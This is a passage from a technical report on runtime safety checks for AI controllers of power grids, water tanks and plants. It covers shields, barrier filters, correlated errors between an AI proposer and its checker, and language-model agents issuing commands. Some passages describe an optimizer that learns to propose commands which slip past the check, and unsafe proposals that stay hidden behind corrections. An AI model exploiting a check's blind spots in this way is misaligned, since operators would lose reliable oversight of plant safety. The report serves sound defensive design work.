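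Repeatedly replacing rejected actions with the nearest allowed ones can leave the plant stuck. Some hydroelectric turbines vibrate badly in a middle range of outputs, say between 40 and 60 MW. If an optimizer raises the output in steps of 5 MW, it reaches 40 MW and then proposes 45. The check changes this back to 40 MW, the nearest allowed output, and does the same at every later step, even though a single jump to 60 MW might have been fine.

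Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that controllers built on barrier functions can create unintended resting points even in a linear system with one convex unsafe region. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied filters that change a working controller's output as little as possible. Even if the controller alone would bring the system to its target from any starting state, adding the filter can make the system settle at the edge of the safe set, circle indefinitely or drift away without bound. They prove that the resting points don't depend on which barrier function the engineer picks for a given safe set, so retuning *γ* will not remove them. The system stays in safe states throughout, so a test that counts only broken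 limits would miss the problem.

### When stopping is not safe

A chemical plant can often respond to trouble by shutting down, but many other kinds of infrastructure can't. If a data centre produces 1 MW of heat and its cooling loop holds 20 tonnes of water, the water warms by 10°C in about 14 minutes once the chiller stops. A power grid has to match generation to demand continuously, and shutting it down would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

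The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how several ordinary fallbacks can fail together. This account comes from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. High voltage caused generators to disconnect. They had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Spain's shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, needed manual switching. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time.

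The automatic defence plans disconnected customers. This helps when frequency is falling for lack of generation, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It also reduces the load on the lines, and ENTSO-E lists lower line loading among the reasons the voltage had risen. AI played no part in these events, but a check that responded to every rejection by holding setpoints, shedding demand or calling an operator would not have helped in those 24 seconds.

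A check that treats any loss of supply as a broken limit would block an AI from disconnecting some customers to contain a failure. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy never disconnected 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the US energy regulator, said that doing so would have kept the failure local, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the blackout's cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

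A strict check has a similar problem once a limit is broken. Say line 1 has tripped and line 2 is carrying 100 MW against its rating of 80. The optimizer can disconnect only 15 MW of demand. The check predicts 85 MW, which is still above the rating, and rejects the command. The line then stays at 100 MW until a relay trips it and the whole town loses power. The check has to compare the proposal with what will happen if nobody acts. When no action meets every limit, it should allow actions that reduce the violation, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery method does. Engineers should decide beforehand which limits the check may relax and for how long, since a conductor can run hot for some minutes but a voltage collapse can't be tolerated even briefly.

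### Vetoes that lead to a dead end

As the slow pump in the previous section showed, a check that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves no admissible one afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) has a similar example, in which a timing rule causes the problem. The paper introduced shielding to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that earn more. It placed a separate component, the shield, between the learning program and its environment. The idea of a shield came from earlier work on enforcing safety rules in ordinary control software.

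One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the tank holds 97 litres and the learner proposes to open the valve, a check that looks only one second ahead approves, because the tank will then hold at most 99 litres. After that second, the valve must either stay open, which could raise the level to 101 litres, or close too early, which breaks the three-second rule. The shield avoids this by blocking the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

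Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses what happens to the water, within the stated ranges, and the shield chooses the valve position. An algorithm finds all the states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible result is one of these states, so at least one permitted action always remains. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second.

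This is the previous section's safe set in a form that suits switches and timing rules. Any check needs the same property, or rejecting actions can leave the system with no safe action available.

The shield's guarantee holds only within the ranges the model assumes, so it no longer applies if the inflow reaches 3 litres a second. Several limits at once make it harder to ensure that a safe action exists, because each limit may allow some actions while no action satisfies them all. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which at least one action satisfies every barrier function in a filter.

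### False rejections and repeated attempts

The harm from a false rejection depends on what the command was for. If the check wrongly blocks cheap night-time pumping, the utility pays more for electricity. If it wrongly blocks a command that would have relieved an overloaded line, customers may lose power. A single false-rejection rate counts both errors equally, so an operator should record them separately.

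Frequent false rejections also use up operators' attention. A site that receives a command every five minutes gets 288 a day. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of them and refers each to a person, a control room with 40 such sites handles about 115 referrals a day, or one every 12 to 13 minutes. Operators who find that nearly all of these commands are harmless will probably start approving them without much thought, and the check will then no longer protect against the few harmful ones.

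Frequent switching between the proposer and the fallback can also wear out equipment. Suppose the town draws 40 m³/h, and the fallback stops the pump when the tank reaches 480 m³ and returns control to the optimizer as soon as the volume drops below that. The optimizer restarts the pump at 200 m³/h, and a minute later the tank is over 480 m³ again. The fallback stops the pump, and the volume takes about four minutes to fall back below the limit. The pump starts 12 times an hour, which would soon wear out many large motors. If the fallback keeps control until the volume falls to 450 m³, the pump starts about once an hour, but the fallback is in control for most of that hour.

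A proposer may also keep sending the same command, because an optimizer given the same data and no reason for the refusal will normally compute the same answer again. If the check returns the violated limit and the predicted value, such as "line 2 would carry 85 MW against a limit of 80 MW", the optimizer can add a constraint and look for another action. Alternatively, the proposer can send a ranked list of actions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the shield takes the first safe action on the list and chooses its own only if every entry is unsafe. In one of their tests, a robot moving around an obstacle course found the best route only when it could submit three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrected ones.

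Resubmitting a rejected command is a safety problem, because noisy measurements will sometimes cause a check to pass a command it should reject. Suppose a command is slightly over the real limit and has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At one attempt every five minutes, 20 attempts take less than two hours. A check should therefore refuse a repeated command unless the system's state has clearly changed.

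### What a learner learns from corrections

When a check corrects a learning proposer's actions without telling it, the proposer may get no signal that it was wrong. In the tank example at the start of this section, the check reduces every proposal above 110 m³/h to 110. Proposals of 115 and 200 lead to the same volume and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer the learner toward the smaller one. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In an example based on balancing a small drone, they show a learner settling on an unsafe action whose corrected version was not the best safe action.

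The effect can be severe. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning behind a filter can stop altogether. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = *w* ‖*u* − *u*′‖²

where *w* is a constant. A proposal of 115 m³/h now costs 25*w* and a proposal of 200 costs 8,100*w*, so the learner has a reason to move towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties of this kind often worked better than a fixed penalty or none. The penalty also changes what the learner is optimising, so a large *w* could make it avoid useful actions near a limit.

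*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the learner on the safe actions that the equipment carried out. A learner trained on its unsafe proposals may credit them with the good results that the corrections produced. The aim is a learner that can work without the safety filter. Such training would be a poor reason to remove the filter from infrastructure, because safe examples don't guarantee safe behaviour in situations they left out.

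Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield which corrects actions must stay on after training, whether or not training penalized unsafe actions. A plant with such a check may run for a year without incident even though its AI controller proposes unsafe actions every day. Operators can detect this only if the check records the original proposals as well as the commands it sent.

### The Grid2Op study

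*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield on Grid2Op, a grid simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would be overloaded. The study compares a flat policy that chooses actions directly, a shield without a hierarchical policy, a hierarchical policy without a shield, and the two combined. The hierarchical policy picks abstract changes to the network and leaves their execution to a lower layer.

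An episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the grid collapses. A peak loading of 1 means that the most heavily loaded line reached its rating.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Flat | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not given |
| | Flat with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
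| Small grid, line outage | Flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Flat | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical only | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The best evidence for the shield is the outage test, where it tripled the flat policy's survival, although the average line peak was still 14% above the rating. The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield intervened only once every four episodes, so most of that improvement must have come from something else. Malik didn't run the hierarchical policy without a shield in this test, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

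The large-grid test provides little evidence about the shield's effect, because every variant, including the flat policy with no protection, survived all 200 steps. Grid2Op benchmarks normally use five-minute steps, so 200 steps cover less than 17 hours.

The description of the shield is also inconsistent. In the main text, the shield replaces a vetoed action with the safe action that changes the fewest controls, but in the appendix the replacement is no action. According to the appendix, the only actions available were doing nothing and disconnecting a single line, so the two rules differ only when doing nothing is unsafe, such as after an outage has already overloaded a line. The stress test was meant to examine this case. The paper also still contains an instruction to replace its figures with images from a draft.

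In the small-grid tests, the averages come from only 20 or 30 episodes, all simulated. The more basic weakness is that the shield makes its predictions with the same simulator that scores the result. This makes its model of the grid perfect, so the study can't show what happens when the model has a wrong line rating or breaker position.

Better tests of grid-operating agents exist, although they don't test a veto of this kind. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany on *RL2Grid*, which uses month-long episodes. They added a simple rule that lets the agent act only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. On a 14-substation grid, this raised the survival of an agent trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, from 74% to 99% of the month. For another algorithm, survival rose from 7% to 86%. Much of the harm apparently came from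 agents acting unnecessarily, and a shield that blocks bad actions in normal conditions may also help by preventing unnecessary actions.

The rule was not enough on larger grids. On a grid with 118 substations, maintenance and random line failures, the best agent survived 28% of the month, a little over eight days. Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents with penalties for breaking limits, but those agents overloaded lines even more severely than agents trained without penalties. This fits Su and colleagues' distinction between penalties, which only encourage an agent to respect limits, and corrections or shields, which can enforce them if the model is right.

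In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tested agents on five unseen weeks for each of three grids. Their agent acts only when the grid is near its limits and chooses among the actions that a neural network predicts will cause the least overload. On the 14-substation grid, it survived every week, as did a controller that simulated every candidate action one step ahead, a method closely related to Malik's shield. On the 118-substation grid, where an adversary could disconnect up to three lines at once, their agent lasted an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, while a specialised competition-winning design lasted 718, or about two and a half days.

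## Why the check must not share the AI's statistical machinery

Malik's shield used the same simulator that scored the result, so its predictions could not be wrong in the test. A check on a real plant has a related weakness if it is a model trained on data, because it may misjudge the same commands that the proposer misjudges. The check adds protection only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the proposer.

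### The arithmetic of failing together

Say the proposer fails when it sends an unsafe command, and the check fails when it would misjudge the case in front of it. Suppose each fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the component has to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000. Now suppose that 10% of each component's failures have a common cause that defeats both at once. Reliability engineers call this fraction *β*. With *p* for the failure rate of each component, the chance becomes

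*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

The two components now fail together on about 1.08 of every 1,000 commands, roughly eleven times as often as before. A site that receives a command every five minutes handles about 105,000 a year, so it now carries out about 114 unsafe commands a year instead of about 11.

If engineers made the check's separate errors ten times rarer but left the common cause unchanged, the rate would fall only from 1.08 to 1.01 in 1,000.

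An ordinary accuracy test can also hide the problem. This check is right in 99% of cases overall, but it catches only 89% of the unsafe commands this proposer sends.

Researchers usually measure the correlation *ρ* between two components' errors instead of *β*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the conversion for components with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

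chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each component fails 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail together 1.09 times in 1,000, almost the same as with a *β* of 10%. With a correlation of 1, they always fail together, so the check catches nothing.

### How learned components come to share errors

Google used one neural network to check another in an early version of its data-centre cooling system. Even networks with different designs can share errors if they learned from the same records. Suppose a flow meter read 5% low for two years before anyone noticed. An optimizer and a check that both trained on data from those years will both underestimate how much water a pump delivers, so the check will miss the optimizer's error.

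They can also share inputs during operation, as with the stuck level sensor in the first tank example. And they tend to be weakest in the same conditions, such as a heatwave with two lines out of service, because neither was trained on anything similar. *GURU* warns that a learned model's confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where the model can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

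Optimization makes shared errors worse, because an optimizer searches for actions that look good, and some actions look good only because the model misjudges them. Take a line rated at 80 MW and 100 possible schedules, each of which would really load it to 84 MW. A learned model predicts the loading with a typical error of 2 MW, and the errors for different schedules are unrelated. For any one schedule, the chance that the model predicts less than 80 MW is about 2.3%. The chance that it does so for at least one of the 100 is

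1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The optimizer compares all 100 schedules. Those that overload the line are probably cheap, because they use capacity the line doesn't have, so the optimizer is likely to choose one of the misjudged schedules. A check built on the same model repeats the error and releases the command every time. A check whose errors are just as large but unrelated to the first model's would release it about 2.3% of the time.

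A check can have this weakness without containing a neural network. Suppose an AI learns to run the 500 m³ tank in a simulator, but silt has reduced the real tank's capacity to 470 m³. Over thousands of simulated nights, the AI learns that filling the tank to 495 m³ on cheap electricity saves money. A check that runs the same simulator also predicts 495 m³ and approves, and the real tank overflows by 25 m³. Operators who seldom filled the tank above 450 m³ might never have discovered the error, but the AI will overfill the tank every night that electricity is cheap. Even if the simulator's equations are correct, the check needs its own figure for the tank's capacity, preferably from a recent survey.

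### Programs written apart that failed together

The classic evidence on shared errors comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

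Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

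Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero or 180 degrees but not both. The programmers found the same parts of the problem hard, and students at different universities made the same errors. Knight and Leveson did not blame either mistake on the specification.

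The experiment covered one small application, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment 40 years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found the same pattern. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle passing through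 three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Programs in all three languages made this mistake, so changing the programming language did not remove it.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding a second component but do not eliminate it. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131. Part of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. But the share that never failed also rose, from 56% of individual programs to 68% of groups.

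Testing can't easily establish how much value is left. To show with 95% confidence that two components fail together at most once in a million demands, an engineer needs about three million demands without a joint failure. At one command every five minutes, this takes 28 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the very high reliabilities that life-critical systems need. The case for independence has to rest on how the components were built.

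### Language models that make the same mistakes

A utility might buy its check from a different AI company, hoping that this would make the check independent. Studies of language models give some idea of how well this would work, although they mostly use exam questions rather than plant commands.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike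 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

Gorbett and colleagues tested how much it helps to choose a model from another family. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of the joint errors, so a more accurate check from the same family could be better than a less accurate one from another family.

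If a correlation of 0.26 also held between two components that each fail once in 100 demands, they would fail together about 2.7 times in 1,000 demands, or 27 times as often as if their failures were independent. The correlation may not hold at such low failure rates, because the models in this study made errors much more often.

Adding more models does not reliably prevent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that testing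 models in pairs can underestimate how often they all fail together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of AI models from three companies over 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than many of the models in these studies, so they fail together less often. But the findings on accuracy suggest that the mistakes they still make will overlap more.

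### Networks that approximate power flow

Researchers working on power grids have instead studied how much worse a neural network's errors can be than its tests show. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks to predict the cheapest generator outputs for a given pattern of demand, under the DC equations. Each customer's demand could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each of seven grids, they solved 100,000 random cases, used 80% of them for training and kept the rest for testing.

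They then searched for the worst case over every possible pattern of demand. This is feasible because each neuron in these networks either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once each neuron is fixed in one of these two modes, the whole network reduces to linear equations. A solver works through the combinations of modes, ruling out large groups at a time, until it has proved that no case is worse than the one it has found.

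On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in 100,000 samples was 15.6 MW. The search found one of 511 MW, about 33 times as large. Across the grids, the proven worst violations averaged 6.7 times the worst ones in the samples. The average errors on test cases looked small, so an engineer relying on them would have had little warning. On the 57-bus grid, by contrast, the search proved that no demand pattern in the range could cause a line overload.

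Venzke and colleagues also found that the worst cases lay at the edge of the demand range, so using a neural network only well inside its training range reduces the risk. On three grids, cutting 8 percentage points off each end of the range reduced every worst-case figure by more than 80%. An optimizer that controls batteries or flexible demand could push a grid towards these edges, although the study did not test one.

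Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues extended this work to the AC equations and to grids of up to 793 buses in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). They trained one set of networks normally and another with a penalty on the worst violation that a fast verification method could not rule out. The figures below are for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. They show how far outside its limits a voltage could go, in per unit.

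| Grid | Worst in test cases, normal training | Proven bound, normal training | Proven bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

These calculations give only upper limits, unlike the exact search for the DC networks. The true worst case for the 793-bus network is surely far below 53 per unit and could be quite small, but nobody can release a command based on that bound. The penalty improves the bounds enormously for a moderate increase in training time, 42% on the largest grid. A possible violation of 0.35 per unit is still far too large, because grids normally keep voltages within about 0.1 per unit of nominal.

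### The case for a learned check

One way supporters of learned models answer these results is to teach the network physics. Training penalizes a physics-informed network whenever its output violates the governing equations, so the network can learn about conditions for which there are no measurements. This is attractive for a grid, where dangerous conditions are rare and the equations are well known. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), such penalties cut the worst-case violation of generator limits by at least 25%. That helps, but a network that could exceed a limit by 400 MW might still exceed it by 300 MW. The penalty tends to reduce violations at the points used in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will satisfy the equations at those points or any others.

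Constraint layers force a network's output to be admissible by making the correction to the nearest admissible action the network's last layer. Training runs through this layer, so the network learns to make suggestions that need little correction. Donti's *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems* describes a version for control problems that provably keeps the system stable even if the network is untrained and its weights are random. Another version, DC3, uses a power flow solver to complete the network's answer and a correction step to remove constraint violations. On test cases for a 57-bus grid, DC3 satisfied every constraint, came within about 0.3% of the conventional solver's cost and ran about ten times as fast.

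These results show that neural networks can respect physical limits. But the guarantee holds even when the network's weights are random, so it can't come from anything the network learned. It comes from the equations in the last layer, which do the same job as a physical check. If that layer contains a wrong line rating, training will have fitted the network to the wrong rating. A separate check after that layer, using separately obtained data, is still useful.

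A third answer is calibrated uncertainty. A network that reports its confidence could handle the easy cases itself and pass the doubtful ones to a solver. If it is well calibrated, about 99% of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence are correct. But calibration describes an average over cases like those in the data. An optimizer doesn't pick cases at random, as the example with 100 schedules showed, and can end up choosing mainly from the 1% that are wrong. *GURU* also cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data. The estimates are still useful as a reason to reject a command or check it more closely.

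Formal verification is the best answer of the four. It can prove something about every input in a range, which testing cannot do. Suppose a verifier proved that a network never underestimates the flow on line 2 by more than 4 MW, for any demand in the permitted range and with the breakers in their present positions. A check could then accept predictions of up to 76 MW on the 80 MW line. That guarantee would be as good as one from a conventional model with the same margin, regardless of how the network had learned.

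The bounds are still too wide for this on larger grids. A proof for one grid layout also does not automatically cover another, so the neural network needs a new proof if an operator opens a line. The proof compares the neural network with the equations rather than with the real grid, so errors in the equipment data remain. There is less to gain for plain power flow, since Donnot and colleagues found that conventional solvers can be as fast as learned models.

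IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) suggests using a neural network to screen a very large number of operating scenarios and conventional tools to examine the few critical ones. This works well for finding problems that operators would otherwise have missed, but it is riskier inside a check. If the network selects 50 outages for the solver to test and discards 16,000 others, the check effectively treats those 16,000 as safe based only on the network's output. A check could use the network to choose which outages to test first, as long as the solver or a proven bound eventually covers the rest.

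### Proposing a proof and accepting it

Finding a proof is often much harder than confirming one, and learned models can help with the hard part without having to be trusted. Suppose a controller holds a tank at a target level. Let *x* be the distance from the target, and suppose the controller makes *x* change at a rate of −2*x* per hour. To prove that the level always returns to the target, an engineer can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling. Here *x*² works, because its rate of change is

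2*x* × (−2*x*) = −4*x*²

which is negative everywhere except at the target. Confirming this takes one line. For a nonlinear system with many variables, finding a suitable function can take an expert a long time, or fail altogether.

The University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* describes how Jun Liu's team trains a neural network to find such functions. A separate program based on mathematical logic then checks whether the result meets the conditions everywhere in the chosen region. If the network's function is wrong, the verification fails and the team loses some computing time. The learned barrier certificate in the microgrid study by Damare and colleagues worked the same way, as did the quick test that substitutes a candidate power flow solution into the AC equations.

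In all these cases, a learned component makes a proposal, and a verifier that did not learn from data decides whether to accept it. The proposer could even be the same AI that runs the plant, because its errors would not make the verifier accept a false proof, as long as the verifier works correctly and the statement being proved is the right one.

*GURU* applies this division of authority throughout. Besides the physics layer with its veto, the system has a rules engine that tests every important action against fixed limits. The paper contrasts this with the common arrangement in which a language model works with tools, and either that model or a second one judges the result. A second model often shares the first one's training history and blind spots.

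The measured support for the design comes from outside infrastructure. In a system that prepares aircraft simulations, the grids captured 98% of the boundary layer (the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface), but only 85% when the developers switched off the system's fixed rules. This result shows that explicit rules can correct a learned system in routine work, but not how often a physics-based veto would stop a dangerous command at a reactor. Parts of *GURU*'s reactor controller are also still research targets.

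### The gatekeeper proposal

Guaranteed safe AI is the most ambitious plan to separate proposing from deciding. It calls for a mathematical model of the system, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will stay safe in the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, backed this idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation* (2025) describes the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI designed to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

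Dalrymple, who was then leading the programme, explained in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) how this would work on a power grid. Experts, with help from AI, would turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An advanced AI would then produce a narrower AI application for that grid, along with a proof that the application will stay within those limits. Operators would deploy the application only after a separate proof-checker had confirmed the proof, and would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the model's assumptions.

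In this account, the AI does the difficult mathematics and a proof-checker decides, so the gatekeeper, despite its name, does not depend on one AI's opinion of another. It has the same weak points as any physical check. If the grid model omits one open breaker, a proof can be correct for the model without applying to the real grid. The monitoring step is supposed to catch this, but it needs the same reliable measurements as a state estimator.

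The programme has since changed course. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side, but stopped the selection before choosing anyone. ARIA (2025) explained in November that many of the necessary capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon through general progress in AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the core mission is still a mathematical assurance toolkit, but that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. An earlier funding call had included energy networks among its examples, and the new priorities make a test on a power grid less likely in the near term. In June 2025, Dalrymple wrote that significant work remained before the approach could be used in critical infrastructure.

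### How far the rule holds

The evidence supports a rule against giving a learned model the sole power to release a command, but it doesn't support keeping learned models out of the check altogether. They can suggest solutions, search for proofs and decide what to examine first. They can also veto commands. If a command has to pass both the physics check and a learned anomaly detector, the detector can't cause an unsafe acceptance, although it can add false rejections. A network with a proven error bound is an exception to the rule if the bound is small enough and the check confirms that the grid is inside the range the proof covers.

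A physics-based check removes only some of the common causes of failure. In the example at the start of this section, 10% of failures had a common cause. Suppose half of those came from shared learning and half from shared measurements. Replacing the learned check with a physics-based one would remove the half that came from shared learning, lowering the rate of joint failures from 1.08 to 0.59 in 1,000. That is still almost six times the rate if failures were independent, and only separate measurements can lower it much further.

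Shared equipment data can also make the optimizer and the check fail together. If both read line ratings from the same database, one typing error makes both wrong. An optimizer can exploit errors in the physics model too. If it learns from its rejections, it may gradually come to propose commands that cause overloads the check misses, simply because those commands get through.

Designers can also be a common cause of failure. An engineer who believes a valve closes in one minute, when it takes ten, will build that belief into both the optimizer's training and the check's equations. The same applies if a utility has a coding agent write both the optimizer and the check. The physics in the check would in principle be independent of the AI's training data, but the check's code could repeat the optimizer's mistake, much as programs in three languages contained the same wrong circle. At a minimum,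 someone who did not work on the optimizer should derive the check's limits and test cases from the equipment itself.

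## Checking commands from language-model agents

The proposers so far have mostly produced numbers, such as a flow for a pump or an output for a generator, but a language-model agent produces text. It can read an operator's request, a maintenance ticket and a list of alarms, and answer with a command. That command may name a pump that doesn't exist, leave out a unit or request something the plant wasn't built to do. A physical check can't run calculations on a sentence, so the text first has to be converted into a typed command, which consists of an action from a fixed list, named equipment, numbers and units.

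### From a sentence to a typed command

An agent told to "Refill the upper tank before the morning peak" might issue the typed command "run pump, pump 3, 100 m³/h, start 02:00, duration 60 minutes". Agents often write such commands in JSON, a text format that labels each value. An ordinary program can then confirm that the action is on the list, that pump 3 exists and that the flow is between 0 and 200 m³/h.

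Range checks miss some mistakes. If the agent means 30 m³/h but enters 30 litres per second, the pump will run at 108 m³/h. Both flows are within the pump's range, so only a prediction of the tank level can show whether the difference matters.

Agents can also produce a valid command for the wrong task. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an agent for assessing new grid connections, reports 100% parsing accuracy over 50 scenarios, but the agent picked the right tool in 84% of them. Its language model, DeepSeek-V3, is now old, and newer models probably choose better. Their choices still need to be checked, because a format test can't detect a wrong one.

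Formatting errors are easier to handle. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a program between the agent and its tools repaired unambiguous errors, such as a line number written as text. The small model Command-R needed about 51 such conversions per run, and GPT-5.5 needed none. These repairs are reasonable in a planning study. With a live breaker, a wrong guess could open a different line, so it is safer to refuse the command and ask the agent to rewrite it.

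### The same words in two states

Even a clear command may be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next. "Open inlet valve for filling" is safe when the tank is 50% full and dangerous when it is 96% full. A filter that reads only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Choosing at random is no better, since it also gets one of the two right on average.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested whether language models can tell safe commands from unsafe ones, using 15 commands for industrial machines. They paired each command with one machine state that made it safe and one that made it unsafe, and counted a pair only if a model judged both correctly. None of four small open models could reliably distinguish the two cases using only the command's text, even when they also had the safety rules. When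 the machine's state was added, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A stronger model would probably do better with the state, but no model can work out a tank level it has not been given.

Without the state, one model allowed every command and was right in 17 of 50 cases, while another denied every command and was right in 33. Neither distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones. The second model's overall accuracy was almost twice as high only because the test contained more unsafe cases.

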